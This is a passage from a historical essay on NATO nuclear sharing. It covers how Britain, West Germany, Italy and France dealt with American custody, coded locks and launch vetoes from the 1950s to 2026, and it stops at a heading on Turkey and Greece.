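The Cuban missile crisis showed how little consultation British officials expected. President Kennedy had promised to telephone Macmillan before doing anything drastic, but Britain's military chiefs thought that notice of an invasion of Cuba might come as "information rather than consultation". Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, gave a similar warning. Cross later recalled that he could not get through to Strategic Air Command during the crisis, though one of his staff officers remembered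 continuous contact. Kennedy broke no nuclear promise, because the Murphy-Dean agreement did not cover a conventional attack on Cuba. But a procedure that required two leaders to speak personally looks fragile if the call might come too late for London to affect the decision.

A British veto might not have changed the course of a war. Ministers observed in March 1983 that if Britain refused, the president would still have many other weapons under sole American control. They also thought the cruise missiles in Britain were unlikely to be used in the first nuclear strike. This weakens the case for the key, but also the ministers' own objection to it, because a British refusal would have done little to reduce deterrence if the president could easily use other weapons.

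The cruise missiles left Britain by 1991 under an American-Soviet treaty, and no president had asked to fire them. A British key would have let a prime minister block a nuclear attack from British soil even if Washington broke its promise or could not reach London, but the president could still have started a nuclear war with missiles based elsewhere.

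## West Germany and Italy: why allies accepted weapons they could not unlock

Unlike Britain, which already had its own nuclear weapons when it argued about keys, West Germany and Italy had none. Their forces could use American weapons only if the president released them, and once the United States fitted its locks, those forces would also need an American code. Both governments still accepted the weapons and the restrictions as part of a bargain, and both sought a larger role in NATO's nuclear arrangements. The documents show fairly well what they hoped to gain, although many record what American officials thought the Germans and Italians wanted.

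### How little Bonn and Rome asked at first

In May 1954, while West Germany was still under Allied occupation, the Pentagon asked the State Department to arrange for the storage of complete nuclear weapons there and, if feasible, an unrestricted right to use them. *Memorandum of Negotiations Looking to Obtaining Storage and Use Rights* (Smith, 1954) records that in July James Conant, the senior American diplomat in Bonn, told Chancellor Konrad Adenauer that nuclear components for artillery shells would soon arrive. Conant also asked for an assurance that the United States could store atomic weapons at its German bases after the occupation ended and use them from there in an emergency. Adenauer took note of the shipment and said he would like to consider the request. Within two weeks his aide Walter Hallstein had approved it and asked the Americans not to send the chancellor a formal written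 request.

The State Department's legal adviser thought even this was unnecessary, because the United States already had the rights and might weaken them by asking. Smith's draft therefore recommended dropping the negotiations. It predicted more trouble from Britain and France, which would probably expect to be consulted before the United States used atomic weapons from their zones of Germany. West Germany stayed silent partly because it lacked full sovereignty, but Hallstein's request suggests that Bonn also preferred to have nothing in writing.

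Italy was fully sovereign, but like West Germany it did not object to the weapons or ask when or how the United States might use them, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. A 1961 cable from the U.S. Embassy in Rome described the Italians as very cooperative. They had let weapons in under informal arrangements, had gone along with weapons at Aviano air base without approving them even informally, and had never tried to find out how many there were.

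### Italy asks for a say

The Italian government had a harder time at home. In January 1958 the defense minister, Paolo Emilio Taviani, was preparing to announce that Italy would take American Jupiter missiles. According to *Memorandum of Conversation* (Rogers, 1958), he wanted to point out that Italians would man them, so their use would be "entirely subject to Italian control". When Communists later demonstrated against the missiles, the government said that national authorities would have exclusive control and that nobody could use the missiles without its consent, according to IAI, a research institute in Rome. The claim of exclusive control was misleading, because the United States kept the warheads. The claim about consent was sounder, since a NATO command history described by Unredacted (2013) mentions plans for NATO's supreme commander to control the launch with the consent of both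 governments.

In 1961 Italy asked for the same right over the other American weapons on its soil, and for consultation on their number. The State Department (1961) told its embassy to resist, because no other country's stockpile agreement had such a clause and other allies might ask for one if they heard about it. Officials also feared that a promise of consent could lead to requests for "physical operational control procedures" to enforce it, which might slow NATO's response in an emergency. The British debate of 1983 showed they were right that a government with a promise might then ask for a device.

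American negotiators argued that Italy already had a voice because Italian officers took part in planning at NATO's military headquarters. The U.S. Embassy in Rome reported that this argument had convinced no one. The refusal had made the Italians suspect that Washington meant to store more weapons in Italy than the country's defense required. The ambassador recommended giving way and noted that Italy had some leverage because it could limit the number of weapons by restricting storage space.

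Italy got most of what it wanted in an exchange of notes with the United States on 13 January 1962. The U.S. Embassy in Rome's *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (1962) reproduces the notes, in which the two governments agreed to decide on any use of American weapons located in Italy "only in agreement" with each other. Military authorities would arrange to keep Rome informed of the numbers of weapons. Under the notes, each government would make its decision based on the circumstances and its duty under the NATO treaty to help an ally under attack, which gave Washington an argument against an Italian refusal. For bombs and shells, this was a joint decision like Britain's, and Italy had no code or key to enforce it.

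### Protection against a Soviet attack

Fear of the Soviet army was the most obvious reason to accept the weapons. By 1951 American officials had concluded that Soviet forces could overrun Western Europe, and Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, writes that NATO saw nuclear weapons as its only means of defense against them. The alternative was a much larger conventional army, and NATO was far from having one. The staff briefing that Lemnitzer (1962) sent the White House, *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*, cited a recent study of the central front. Of about 23 divisions assigned there for the first day of a war, only seven were rated good or excellent. Belgium and the Netherlands not only accepted the weapons but asked for storage sites for their own forces, according to Unredacted.

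Protection explains why an ally would want American weapons nearby, but American units could have fired them all. The need for protection therefore does not explain why German and Italian pilots should train to drop them, especially as the shorter-range weapons would have exploded on German soil.

### A weapon they could not soon build

Adenauer had promised in 1954 that West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons, as part of the settlement that ended the occupation and brought the country into NATO. American weapons at least gave German forces nuclear arms to use in a war. The political scientist Paolo Foradori lists an "acceptable path" to the bomb among Italy's original purposes in hosting them.

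Some evidence suggests that the Germans kept the idea of their own bomb in reserve. The American embassy in Bonn reported in July 1962 that Germany had no deliberate intention of starting a weapons program, but that some leaders had the possibility at the back of their minds. Burr, in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question Part 1, 1954-1964*, found much American worry about a German bomb but no American evidence of a German program. In 1963 Kai-Uwe von Hassel, the German defense minister, assured President Kennedy that his country would not go on nuclear "adventures", alone or with France.

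A German program would also have been very dangerous for Germany. Kennedy told the British defence minister in September 1962 that if Germany began one, the United States might have to "haul out" of Europe. He may not have said this to the Germans, but they could have guessed it. German leaders therefore had to compare a locked American bomb with no bomb. If they had been set on a bomb they could fire alone, an American one would have been a poor substitute even without a lock.

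### Status and training

American officials were sure that rank mattered to the Germans. At a White House meeting in February 1963 (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation*), Kennedy asked why the Germans wanted a new arrangement if they trusted the United States so much. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, answered that they wanted "first-class citizenship", and that a part in a nuclear force was a symbol of it. Livingston Merchant, Kennedy's negotiator, thought they would pay a lot of money for this. Rostow's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Policy Planning Council* (1965) described the mood in Germany as "lonely and unfairly treated", the worst he could recall in twenty years. Foradori also lists international status first among Italy's aims.

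Training gave this status some substance. The 1962 briefing listed 311 strike aircraft in non-American NATO forces, and their crews had to learn to handle nuclear weapons. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary, thought the real benefit of sharing was educational, but he doubted that handling missiles taught anyone much about strategy, because the French had missiles and, in his opinion, still did not understand it.

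Status is a weaker explanation for accepting the weapons if it means equality. Patrick Gordon Walker, the British foreign secretary, argued in 1964 that equality came from control, not from manning the weapons. By that standard, having pilots who would carry American bombs did not make West Germany the equal of Britain, which had its own. It did make West Germany more important in NATO than a country that only provided storage sites.

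### Keeping the Americans in

The need for an American release brought the president into the decision to use a bomb from the beginning, and American custodians would be at the German base when the fighting started. If Germany could have fired the bomb alone, Washington might have stayed out of the war. Rostow told Kennedy that the Germans did not trust the British, the French or the Italians, and wanted an arrangement that would keep the United States "inextricably tied to them". He thought control was therefore not an urgent question in Bonn. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964), Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, told British ministers in December 1964 that von Hassel had told him he was worried about American isolationism and did not want Germany to be left alone.

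This reason best explains why an ally would tolerate a lock, because an American veto was also proof of American involvement. Its weakness is that nothing obliged the president to send the code, although custodians and locked bombs made it harder for him to ignore an invasion. The evidence is also second-hand, and Rostow and McNamara both had an interest in believing that the Germans did not mind the veto.

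### A share in planning

Planning mattered less at first than it did later. At Athens in 1962, NATO ministers had agreed on general guidelines for consulting one another about nuclear use, but nobody had settled how NATO would reach a decision. Italy's complaint in 1961 shows that seats at a military headquarters did not satisfy a government that wanted to know what was on its territory. In Germany, demand for a say in nuclear decisions grew with the number of weapons. Von Hassel told McNamara that his government was afraid of its own people, and that if Germany had no part in a nuclear force, some Germans would push for more. By 1964 the allies had spent four years arguing about a fleet meant to give them that say.

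### The Multilateral Force

The United States proposed the Multilateral Force to NATO in December 1960, and Kennedy revived the idea two years later. The final plan was for a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Several allies would own the fleet jointly, and each ship would have a crew of mixed nationalities. A *New York Times* article of December 1965, reprinted in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2000), put the cost at $5 billion. Germany offered to split 80 percent of the cost equally with the United States, so each would have paid about $2 billion.

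Mixed crews were a human safeguard. Every ship would carry sailors from several countries, so no government could withdraw its part of the fleet or fire the missiles alone. The Americans offered one of their own destroyers for a trial to show that such a crew could work. Rusk reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* that Germany, Italy, Greece, Turkey and Britain all wanted to join.

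The voting rule was harder to settle. In February 1963, Kennedy approved unanimity as the American negotiating position, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. By the end of 1965, the *Times* described a rule that required an order from the president and at least two other heads of government to fire the missiles, although the allies had not worked out the system. Germany could not have fired the missiles without the United States under either rule, but unanimity would also have given it a veto over any launch.

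The voting rule can greatly change how often a launch is approved. Suppose the force has five members, and each has a 90 percent chance of approving a particular launch, independently of the others. If the rule is unanimity, all five agree only 59 percent of the time. If the president and any two of the other four are enough, the order goes out about 90 percent of the time, almost as often as if the president decided alone. Real governments would influence one another, which would narrow the gap between the two rules.

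The law was a further obstacle. General Taylor's 1962 staff study concluded that, without a new law or a special international agreement, the United States could only promise to supply such a force with warheads once hostilities began. The president would then have had no more say in the decision than any other leader. Planners of the Multilateral Force wanted to change the law for a different reason. They believed the fleet would be "much more marketable" if the United States exercised control through the president's vote, as other members would through their leaders' votes, instead of through American custodians beside every warhead. This is the clearest evidence that American officials thought visible custody put allies off.

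Kennedy was never comfortable with the project. He suspected that the Germans would lose interest when they realized how little they were getting for their money, and he doubted that the force would attract anyone unless he gave up the veto. He was unwilling to do that because he thought it would amount to admitting that European and American interests differed.

The British did not believe that the Germans had accepted the American veto. In the talks of December 1964, Healey argued that some Germans saw the fleet as a step toward a European force that Washington could not block. Gordon Walker named Hallstein, who had quietly approved American weapons ten years earlier, as one of them. McNamara replied that he had told von Hassel categorically that the veto would stay. But George Ball, the under secretary of state, refused to promise that it would stay forever. He said everyone would have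 to reconsider the agreement if Europe united under a single executive. American officials were therefore reassuring those who feared Germany that the veto was permanent, while telling those who hoped for a united Europe that it might end.

The Soviet Union publicly opposed the fleet, and one of its diplomats warned that it would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease", as Burr recounts. But Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, told his party in November 1964 that Nikita Khrushchev had privately thought the fleet might help prevent a separate German arsenal, because it would bind Germany to the United States. Gomułka disagreed, and official Soviet policy did not change.

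By then a timetable that President Johnson and Chancellor Ludwig Erhard had approved was running out, and Grewe (1964), the German ambassador to NATO, wrote in *Memorandum des Botschafters Grewe, Paris (NATO)* that the project had reached a critical point. France had rejected it, Britain was increasingly opposed, and Germany's offer to pay so much had alarmed smaller allies. In Washington, the military was unimpressed and members of Congress wanted to protect atomic secrets. Johnson declined to press the plan, which was meant to unite the allies but was dividing them. He and Erhard met in December 1965 and issued a communiqué that did not mention the fleet.

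### The Nuclear Planning Group

McNamara had already suggested a cheaper way to give allies a voice, a small committee of defense ministers. NATO turned it into a permanent body, the Nuclear Planning Group, at the end of 1966. The group began with seven seats. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy held four permanently, and other allies took turns in the other three. Members received information about American weapons and plans that they had not seen before, and discussed when NATO might use nuclear weapons and against what targets. In 1969 NATO adopted guidelines for first use that British and German officials had largely drafted.

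The group had no ships, codes or keys. It gave Germany and Italy status and some influence over plans, and it came close to the education in strategy that Healey had recommended. It could not stop the American president from using a weapon or make him release one. NATO's public position is that a nuclear mission needs the group's explicit political approval as well as authorization from the president and the British prime minister, but no lock enforces the requirement for the group's approval.

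West Germany and Italy accepted consultation in place of the fleet. Both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975, giving up the option of building their own nuclear weapons. They did so partly because they would be consulted and partly because the United States pressed them heavily to sign. Still, their acceptance suggests that West Germany had wanted the fleet more as a way to be consulted than as a way to fire missiles.

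### The treaty dispute over sharing

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "directly, or indirectly". Article II forbids other states from receiving either. These rules seem hard to reconcile with a German aircraft carrying an American bomb.

Alberque, who worked on arms control for the American government and NATO, argues that American and Soviet negotiators wrote the two articles so that sharing could continue. The negotiators met for a week in September 1966 at the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York. The Soviet Union gave up hope of using the treaty to weaken NATO in return for an assurance that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime. In April 1967 the United States told its allies in written answers that the treaty dealt with what it prohibited, not with what it permitted, and would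 no longer be binding once the decision had been made to go to war.

In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, Hood (2025) applied the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation and reached a less comfortable conclusion. She distinguished four practices.

| Practice | NATO or American reading | Objectors' reading | Hood's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationing weapons in an ally's territory | Allowed, because control does not pass | A forbidden transfer | Unclear |
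| Training allied crews | The treaty does not address it | A forbidden transfer | Unclear |
| Planning and deciding together | The treaty does not address it | A share of control | Unclear |
| Giving allies the weapons in wartime | The treaty no longer applies | A forbidden transfer of control | Forbidden |

Her argument about wartime is strong. The treaty contains no exception for war, and it lets a state withdraw after three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. That clause would make little sense if the treaty lapsed when fighting began. Alberque's account is good evidence of what two governments intended, but many other states joined, and in 1965 the UN General Assembly had voted 93 to 0 for a treaty "void of any loop-holes".

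If a lock prevents an allied crew from arming a bomb, NATO can more easily argue in peacetime that control has not passed to the ally, even when the bomb hangs under the ally's aircraft. The lock does not help this argument in wartime, because releasing the weapon also means supplying the code.

The dispute became prominent only after the Cold War, according to *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), from the Russian institute PIR Center. Russia accused NATO of violating the treaty in 2014 and 2015. In 2023 Russia began stationing its nuclear weapons in Belarus and training Belarusian personnel, and President Putin defended this by pointing to what the United States had done for decades.

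### Did the allies notice the locks?

The allies seem to have paid the locks little attention, and the stockpile agreements made them easy to overlook. A State Department paper of February 1961 observed that these agreements, including the German one, made custody an American responsibility without defining or implying how the United States would exercise its control. The United States could therefore replace a sentry with a coded switch without renegotiating the agreements.

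Italy's 1962 agreement does not mention locks, but this means little because Kennedy did not order them until five months later. Their absence from later records is stronger evidence that the allies did not object to them. American, British and German officials argued about votes, crews and vetoes in the Multilateral Force through 1963 and 1964, and the available records of those talks do not mention coded locks. When the White House tried to reassure the public in November 1965, it said that the warheads remained in American custody and that nobody could use them without the president's authorization, but it did not mention the locks that helped to ensure this. Secrecy may partly explain these omissions, and German or Italian archives may yet show objections.

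The locks probably did more to make sharing acceptable in Washington than in allied capitals. They addressed part of Congress's complaint, and Kennedy ended his freeze on shipments for allied forces when he ordered work on the locks. For an ally, a lock took away only the ability to use a weapon without permission, which no government could openly admit to wanting. A German general who expected the president to release the bomb in a war lost nothing unless the code failed to arrive. That risk was real. In 1962 the secretary of defense ordered a study of communications with every nuclear site in Europe, and the American commander there had instructions to send surprise test messages. But a communications failure that delayed the code could also have delayed the release order.

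### Nuclear sharing in 2025 and 2026

The United States keeps nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to Hood. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimated in 2026 that there were about 100 bombs, which is a little over 1 percent of the number McNamara expected to have in Europe by 1966. All NATO members except France now belong to the Nuclear Planning Group.

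Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands have all chosen the American F-35A to carry the newest version of the bomb, the B61-12. Dutch F-35As took over the nuclear role in June 2024, and Germany has ordered 35 to replace its Tornados. Britain, which has had no air-dropped nuclear weapon since 1998, announced in June 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35As and rejoin NATO's airborne nuclear mission. The bombs will be American, so Britain has chosen to depend on an American release for these aircraft even though it has its own nuclear-armed submarines. A US Air Force flight to Lakenheath in July 2025 led outside analysts to think that American bombs had returned to Britain, but neither government would confirm it.

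European governments have become less sure that an American president would defend them. Burr traces the renewed German debate about nuclear weapons to Donald Trump's first term. In February 2025 Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in May, said that Germany should talk to Britain and France about whether their nuclear weapons could protect it too. He later said this would add to American protection, not replace it. In March 2025 Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, asked the United States to move some of its nuclear weapons to Poland. The fear of being left alone dates back at least to 1964, when von Hassel hoped that the Multilateral Force would tie the United States to Europe for a long time.

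Foradori thinks the bargain no longer holds for Italy, because the bombs don't bring the prestige or influence that Italian governments once hoped for. But no host government has sent them back during the recent doubts. In March 2025, Europeans worried more about the aircraft than the bombs. German politicians and newspapers asked whether Washington could disable an F-35 from a distance, and the American office that runs the program replied that the aircraft had no "kill switch". The bombs have had locks for decades without causing comparable alarm, probably because they have always belonged to the United States, whereas Germany is paying for the aircraft and expects to fly them without asking permission.

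## France: why it refused weapons under American control

France rejected the arrangement that West Germany and Italy accepted. Between 1958 and 1966 it barred American nuclear weapons from its territory unless it could control them, built its own bomb, declined American Polaris missiles and left NATO's integrated command. Its first refusal came more than two years before Harold Agnew proposed a coded lock, so France was objecting to American custody of the weapons and American authority over their use, whatever device enforced them.

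### What de Gaulle asked for

General Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, six months after NATO had agreed to build up a stock of warheads for allied forces. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, met him on 5 July. According to the State Department's record, Dulles offered to train French forces to use nuclear weapons, help them adapt their equipment and assist with nuclear propulsion for submarines. If a major attack came, NATO forces would use the weapons immediately under plans made in advance, without waiting for a political decision in Washington. Dulles admitted that his government had not yet studied the idea enough to give details.

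De Gaulle replied that France would soon have atomic bombs, though it might need 25 years to build a significant force. He would accept American weapons in the meantime, but not if the order to fire had to come from the United States or NATO's supreme commander. An offer on those terms "had little interest". He wanted nuclear weapons in France to be under French responsibility, with the Americans sharing in the control, which in effect reversed the roles in nuclear sharing. He applied this to missiles, NATO's stockpile and even the weapons of American units, and he wanted the same for weapons in West Germany.

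That evening Louis Joxe, the senior official at the French foreign ministry, confirmed to an American diplomat that France would insist on "primary responsibility". According to the State Department's record, the diplomat answered that American law made this impossible. Joxe understood but thought the problem could probably be solved if de Gaulle felt that France had a significant role in world strategy.

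De Gaulle showed some flexibility about storage, but his conditions were demanding. In his *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower* of 25 May 1959, he wrote that until France had a part in any allied decision to use nuclear weapons, he would not allow them on its soil "unless she herself has complete and permanent control over them". In October he wrote that an arrangement would be possible once the United States, Britain and France agreed that starting a nuclear war anywhere in the world required a joint decision by all three. This would have given France a veto over American strategy as a whole. *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower* had already concluded that the US government was "unwilling or unable to meet fully" the French requests.

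According to the State Department, Eisenhower told de Gaulle in September 1959 that he would never start a nuclear war without consulting his principal allies, except in a surprise attack. He also proposed a direct telephone line like the one between Washington and London. But consultation was weaker than the joint decision Britain had secured for the bases on its territory.

### The American squadrons leave

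On 11 June 1959 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, told the alliance's council that he would move nine American squadrons out of France because they could not have their nuclear weapons there. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* dates the formal announcement to 8 July. *De Gaulle and the nuclear key* (Fackler 1959), a German newspaper article, put the number of fighter-bombers at 200. The squadrons were to go to West Germany and Britain, and Norstad planned to spread the move over six months to keep the atmosphere calm.

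De Gaulle's government might have compromised. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records Norstad's account that Prime Minister Michel Debré had sought special permission for the warheads and at one point believed he had it. De Gaulle then reversed himself and wrote the May letter personally, saying he had lost confidence in subordinates who tried to soften his attitude.

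Eisenhower told Norstad that the United States was willing to give allies control of the weapons "to all intents and purposes" and would keep "titular possession only". Representative Holifield's committee later complained that American possession was only nominal. If both were right, the American veto that de Gaulle rejected in 1959 was weaker than the one other allies accepted after the locks arrived.

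### De Gaulle's argument

De Gaulle explained his position to President Kennedy in Paris in 1961 and to the press on 14 January 1963, in remarks that von Merkatz (1964) reprinted in *Political union of Europe*. His reasoning has three premises.

1. **A state will use nuclear weapons only if its own territory is directly threatened.** While the United States alone had the bomb, it could defend Europe at little risk to itself. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, a president would have to risk them to save Paris. De Gaulle told Kennedy that the same limit applied to the Soviet Union and would apply to France.
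2. **A weapon that another state can withhold does not deter on one's own behalf.** De Gaulle never put it this formally, but it explains why a bomb that needed an American order held so little interest for him.
3. **A small force is enough to deter a large enemy.** He conceded that France would never match the two giants, but its force could kill "millions and millions of men" in seconds. He thought this was bound to affect an aggressor's intentions.

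It follows that France needed a national force.

De Gaulle sometimes stated the first premise more cautiously. In 1963 he said that nobody could know "whether, where, when, how and to what extent" American weapons would defend Europe. General Pierre Gallois, a leading French nuclear strategist, went further and thought no aggressor would take seriously a threat to intervene on behalf of a protégé, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. To explain his doubts, de Gaulle had reminded Eisenhower in November 1959 that the United States stayed out of the First World War until 1917 and did not enter the Second until France had been occupied for eighteen months.

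Arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose the president is 5 percent likely to use nuclear weapons to save France. An American bomb on a French aircraft then has at most a 5 percent chance of being released. If France must also consent, and is 90 percent likely to, the chance falls to 4.5 percent. A second key lets France stop a launch but gives the Soviet Union no additional reason to fear one. The bomb adds to deterrence only if its presence makes the president more willing to act, as some Germans hoped it would.

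The third premise is less secure. Suppose that conquering France is worth 8 units to the Soviet Union, and that an American nuclear attack would do it 100 units of damage. If the chance of an American attack is 5 percent, the expected damage is 5, which is too little to deter the conquest. A French attack that would do 20 units of damage, with a 50 percent chance of happening, has an expected damage of 10, which is enough. But if a Soviet first strike could destroy most of the French force, or if a French president might hesitate to invite the destruction of France, the chance of a French attack might be only 10 percent. Its expected damage would then be 2, and the two threats together would total 7, which is still too little.

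De Gaulle also feared the opposite, that the United States would start a nuclear war France had not chosen. He told Eisenhower in May 1959 that such a war would automatically expose France to "total and immediate destruction". A French bomb could not prevent this. A key to the weapons in France could not prevent it either, because the Americans could fire from elsewhere. This helps explain why he wanted a say over nuclear war anywhere in the world.

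Some of de Gaulle's reasons had little to do with deterrence. He told Kennedy that the French would not obey a government that was not responsible for defending them, and he partly blamed NATO's integrated command for the attitude of the French generals who had just rebelled over Algeria. Pierre Messmer, his armed forces minister, later said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the main idea was political, and that France should have nuclear weapons because other major countries had them. De Gaulle might therefore have wanted the bomb even if he had fully trusted the American guarantee.

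### The American and British replies

Kennedy answered that losing Europe's people and resources would mean certain defeat for the United States. American troops were in Europe partly so that any attack on the allies would automatically be an attack on Americans. According to the State Department's record, de Gaulle replied, "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you", and then asked how anyone could be certain. He had heard that Washington intended to raise the threshold for using nuclear weapons. Kennedy said the purpose was to improve control, because even some American companies and battalions had such weapons and a local clash over Berlin might lead to their use.

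Kennedy's better argument was that, by de Gaulle's reasoning, if France could not trust an American bomb to protect it, West Germany had no reason to trust a French one. De Gaulle replied that the Rhine was much narrower than the Atlantic, so France might feel more closely tied to Germany's defense. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes credibility a matter of degree, which weakens his premise that a country cannot rely on an ally's bomb. Applied strictly, that premise would also have justified a German bomb, which he opposed.

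Soviet leaders did not know what an American president would do either, and that uncertainty could deter them. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964, later estimated that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed a 95 percent chance to feel reassured.

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, publicly criticized de Gaulle on 30 January 1963, after France had ended Britain's negotiations to join the Common Market. He said the French seemed to think Europe could live "without friends and without allies", according to *British Prime Minister Macmillan hits de Gaulle*. On 2 January, his government had privately authorized its ambassador to tell the French that Britain was willing to consider working with them on nuclear weapons, according to Macintyre (1994), *France was offered deal on Polaris to remove EEC veto*.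 Like France, Britain wanted a force it could use alone, but it was prepared to buy the missiles from the United States.

### The Polaris offer

France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. In December 1962, at Nassau in the Bahamas, Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles for its submarines. Kennedy's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* committed Britain to assign these forces to NATO but let it take them back if it decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. Kennedy offered France similar terms.

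Kennedy explained the offer to the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, on 29 December. Alphand (1962) reported in *Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville* that the crews would be entirely French. If France's paramount interests were threatened, they would follow only national orders and would not need foreign radio systems, so they would not have to wait for an American code. France could also go on building other nuclear forces, although Kennedy thought that paying for both would strain its economy.

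He was less generous about the proposed multilateral force. He wanted to give other Europeans, particularly the Germans, "the impression" that they would have a nuclear capability at their disposal, but he did not know who would command the force or decide to use it. Alphand told him he was skeptical.

De Gaulle rejected Polaris at his January press conference, partly for practical reasons. France had neither the submarines to launch the missiles nor thermonuclear warheads to fit them, and by the time it had both, it would probably have its own missiles. He also objected to placing French weapons under foreign command, even with a right to take them back. He asked how France could exercise that right in "the unparalleled moments of nuclear apocalypse". He argued that the French force would rely so heavily on shared communications and procedures that withdrawing it might paralyze it just when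 it had to act. A state can therefore own a weapon with no foreign lock and still depend on its allies to use it.

In August 1963 Kennedy said he recognized France as a nuclear power under the Atomic Energy Act, which made it eligible for secret information, according to a newspaper report archived in Papers Past. That month *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*, by his under secretary of state (Ball, 1963), argued against helping the French program. American policy changed only under President Nixon. DefenceTalk's *US secretly helped French nuclear program* reports that he concluded the United States could not stop the program and should use cooperation as leverage.

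### French units with American warheads

French forces in West Germany nevertheless had American warheads for several years. General Lemnitzer confirmed to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962 that French troops already had equipment that could deliver nuclear weapons. The most detailed account is *French Army Air Defense Missiles* (Dessornes, 2007), an amateur history by a veteran of the missile force.

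| French unit in West Germany | Weapon | When American warheads arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 11th fighter wing, at Bremgarten | Bombs for F-100 aircraft | Before 1964 |
| Two air force missile squadrons, later at Böttingen and Inneringen | Nike Hercules air-defense missiles | From March 1964 |
| Army artillery | Honest John rockets | Date uncertain |

About 150 Americans at each nuclear Nike site maintained the warheads and kept custody of them and their arming plugs, under the same rules the United States applied to its other allies.

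The warheads were in Germany, so they did not break de Gaulle's ban on storage in France. But in 1958 he had also claimed responsibility for weapons in Germany, so he had given way on that point. Dessornes suspects that earlier French governments had made the decision, because de Gaulle was unlikely to have supported it. Still, he had been in power for almost six years when the first Nike warheads arrived, so he must at least have tolerated them. A likely reason is that France had no short-range nuclear weapons of its own until the 1970s.

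The arrangement ended when France left NATO's integrated command. De Gaulle wrote to President Johnson on 7 March 1966 that France intended to regain "the full exercise of her sovereignty" over its territory, quoted in Prospect's *The way we were*. In May American officials said the United States would supply nuclear weapons only to forces with NATO obligations, according to The Press' *Nuclear Weapons* (1966). Theatrum Belli's *Le nucléaire dans l'armée de terre* dates the removal of the warheads intended for French units to the end of June. On 1 July France withdrew 62,000 troops and airmen in Germany from NATO command, The Press' *French Forces* (1966) reported.

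Foreign troops had to leave France by April 1967, but France remained in the alliance. In a statement reproduced in *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence*, the French government argued that its atomic weapons, by their nature, could not be integrated. In *Address given by René Pleven to the French National Assembly* (1966), Pleven, a former prime minister, complained that de Gaulle had given the Soviet Union a present "fit for a king" by expelling the Americans without asking for anything in return.

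### Why West Germany could not do the same

| | France | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons program | Under way by 1958; first test in 1960 | None that American officials had found |
| Legal freedom to build | No treaty barred it | Promised in 1954 not to produce nuclear weapons |
| Main price of refusing American weapons | The cost of its own force and the loss of American help | No nuclear weapons for its forces |
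| Main risk of building its own | Friction with Washington | Possible loss of American troops |

France could accept a bomb under American control or wait a few years for one of its own, a choice West Germany did not have. The same difference may matter for states that want to make their own AI chips.

France's location made refusal less risky. De Gaulle told Kennedy that Germany was the vanguard of Europe's defense and France the second line. After 1966 American forces in West Germany still stood between France and the Soviet army, so France kept much of their protection without hosting them. West Germany had no comparable ally in front of it. France did lose money, though. Time's *NATO* estimated that moving eight more American squadrons could cost the United States $500 million, and that France would lose at least as much in spending by American servicemen over the next few years.

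### What France offers its partners now

French leaders have long said that France's vital interests extend beyond its borders. In 2020 President Emmanuel Macron proposed a "strategic dialogue" on the role of French nuclear weapons in Europe's collective defense and suggested partners could join exercises, according to Le Rubicon's *Les armes nucléaires de la France et l'Europe* (2023). He reopened the subject in March 2025, as European governments began to doubt the American guarantee, but said the French president would still decide whether to use the weapons.

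In March 2026 he went further with a policy he called "dissuasion avancée", or forward deterrence, under which France could temporarily deploy parts of its strategic air force, including nuclear-capable Rafale fighters, in allied countries. La Trompette's *La France crée une nouvelle réalité nucléaire européenne* lists Germany, Poland and Greece among the interested partners. France and Germany also agreed to form a high-level nuclear steering group, and German forces would join that year's French nuclear exercises in a conventional role, according to La Trompette's *La France annonce des exercices conjoints nucléaires avec l'Allemagne*.

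Macron has not offered to share the decision to use the weapons. Partners would get consultation, exercises and perhaps visiting French aircraft, but no key or code. They would have less control than allies have in NATO's nuclear sharing, where allied pilots fly the aircraft and can refuse to take off. The offer is consistent with what de Gaulle told Kennedy in 1961, that France would never give its nuclear weapons to anyone.

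It also leaves France with Kennedy's question of how to convince the Germans that it would use its weapons to defend them. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has not chosen between the two guarantees. At a joint news conference with Macron in July 2026, he said the exercise complemented Germany's commitment to NATO's nuclear sharing, which Germany would continue to uphold, according to the Arms Control Association's *German Military to Join French Nuclear Exercise for First Time* (2026).

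## Turkey and Greece: locks and custody in three crises

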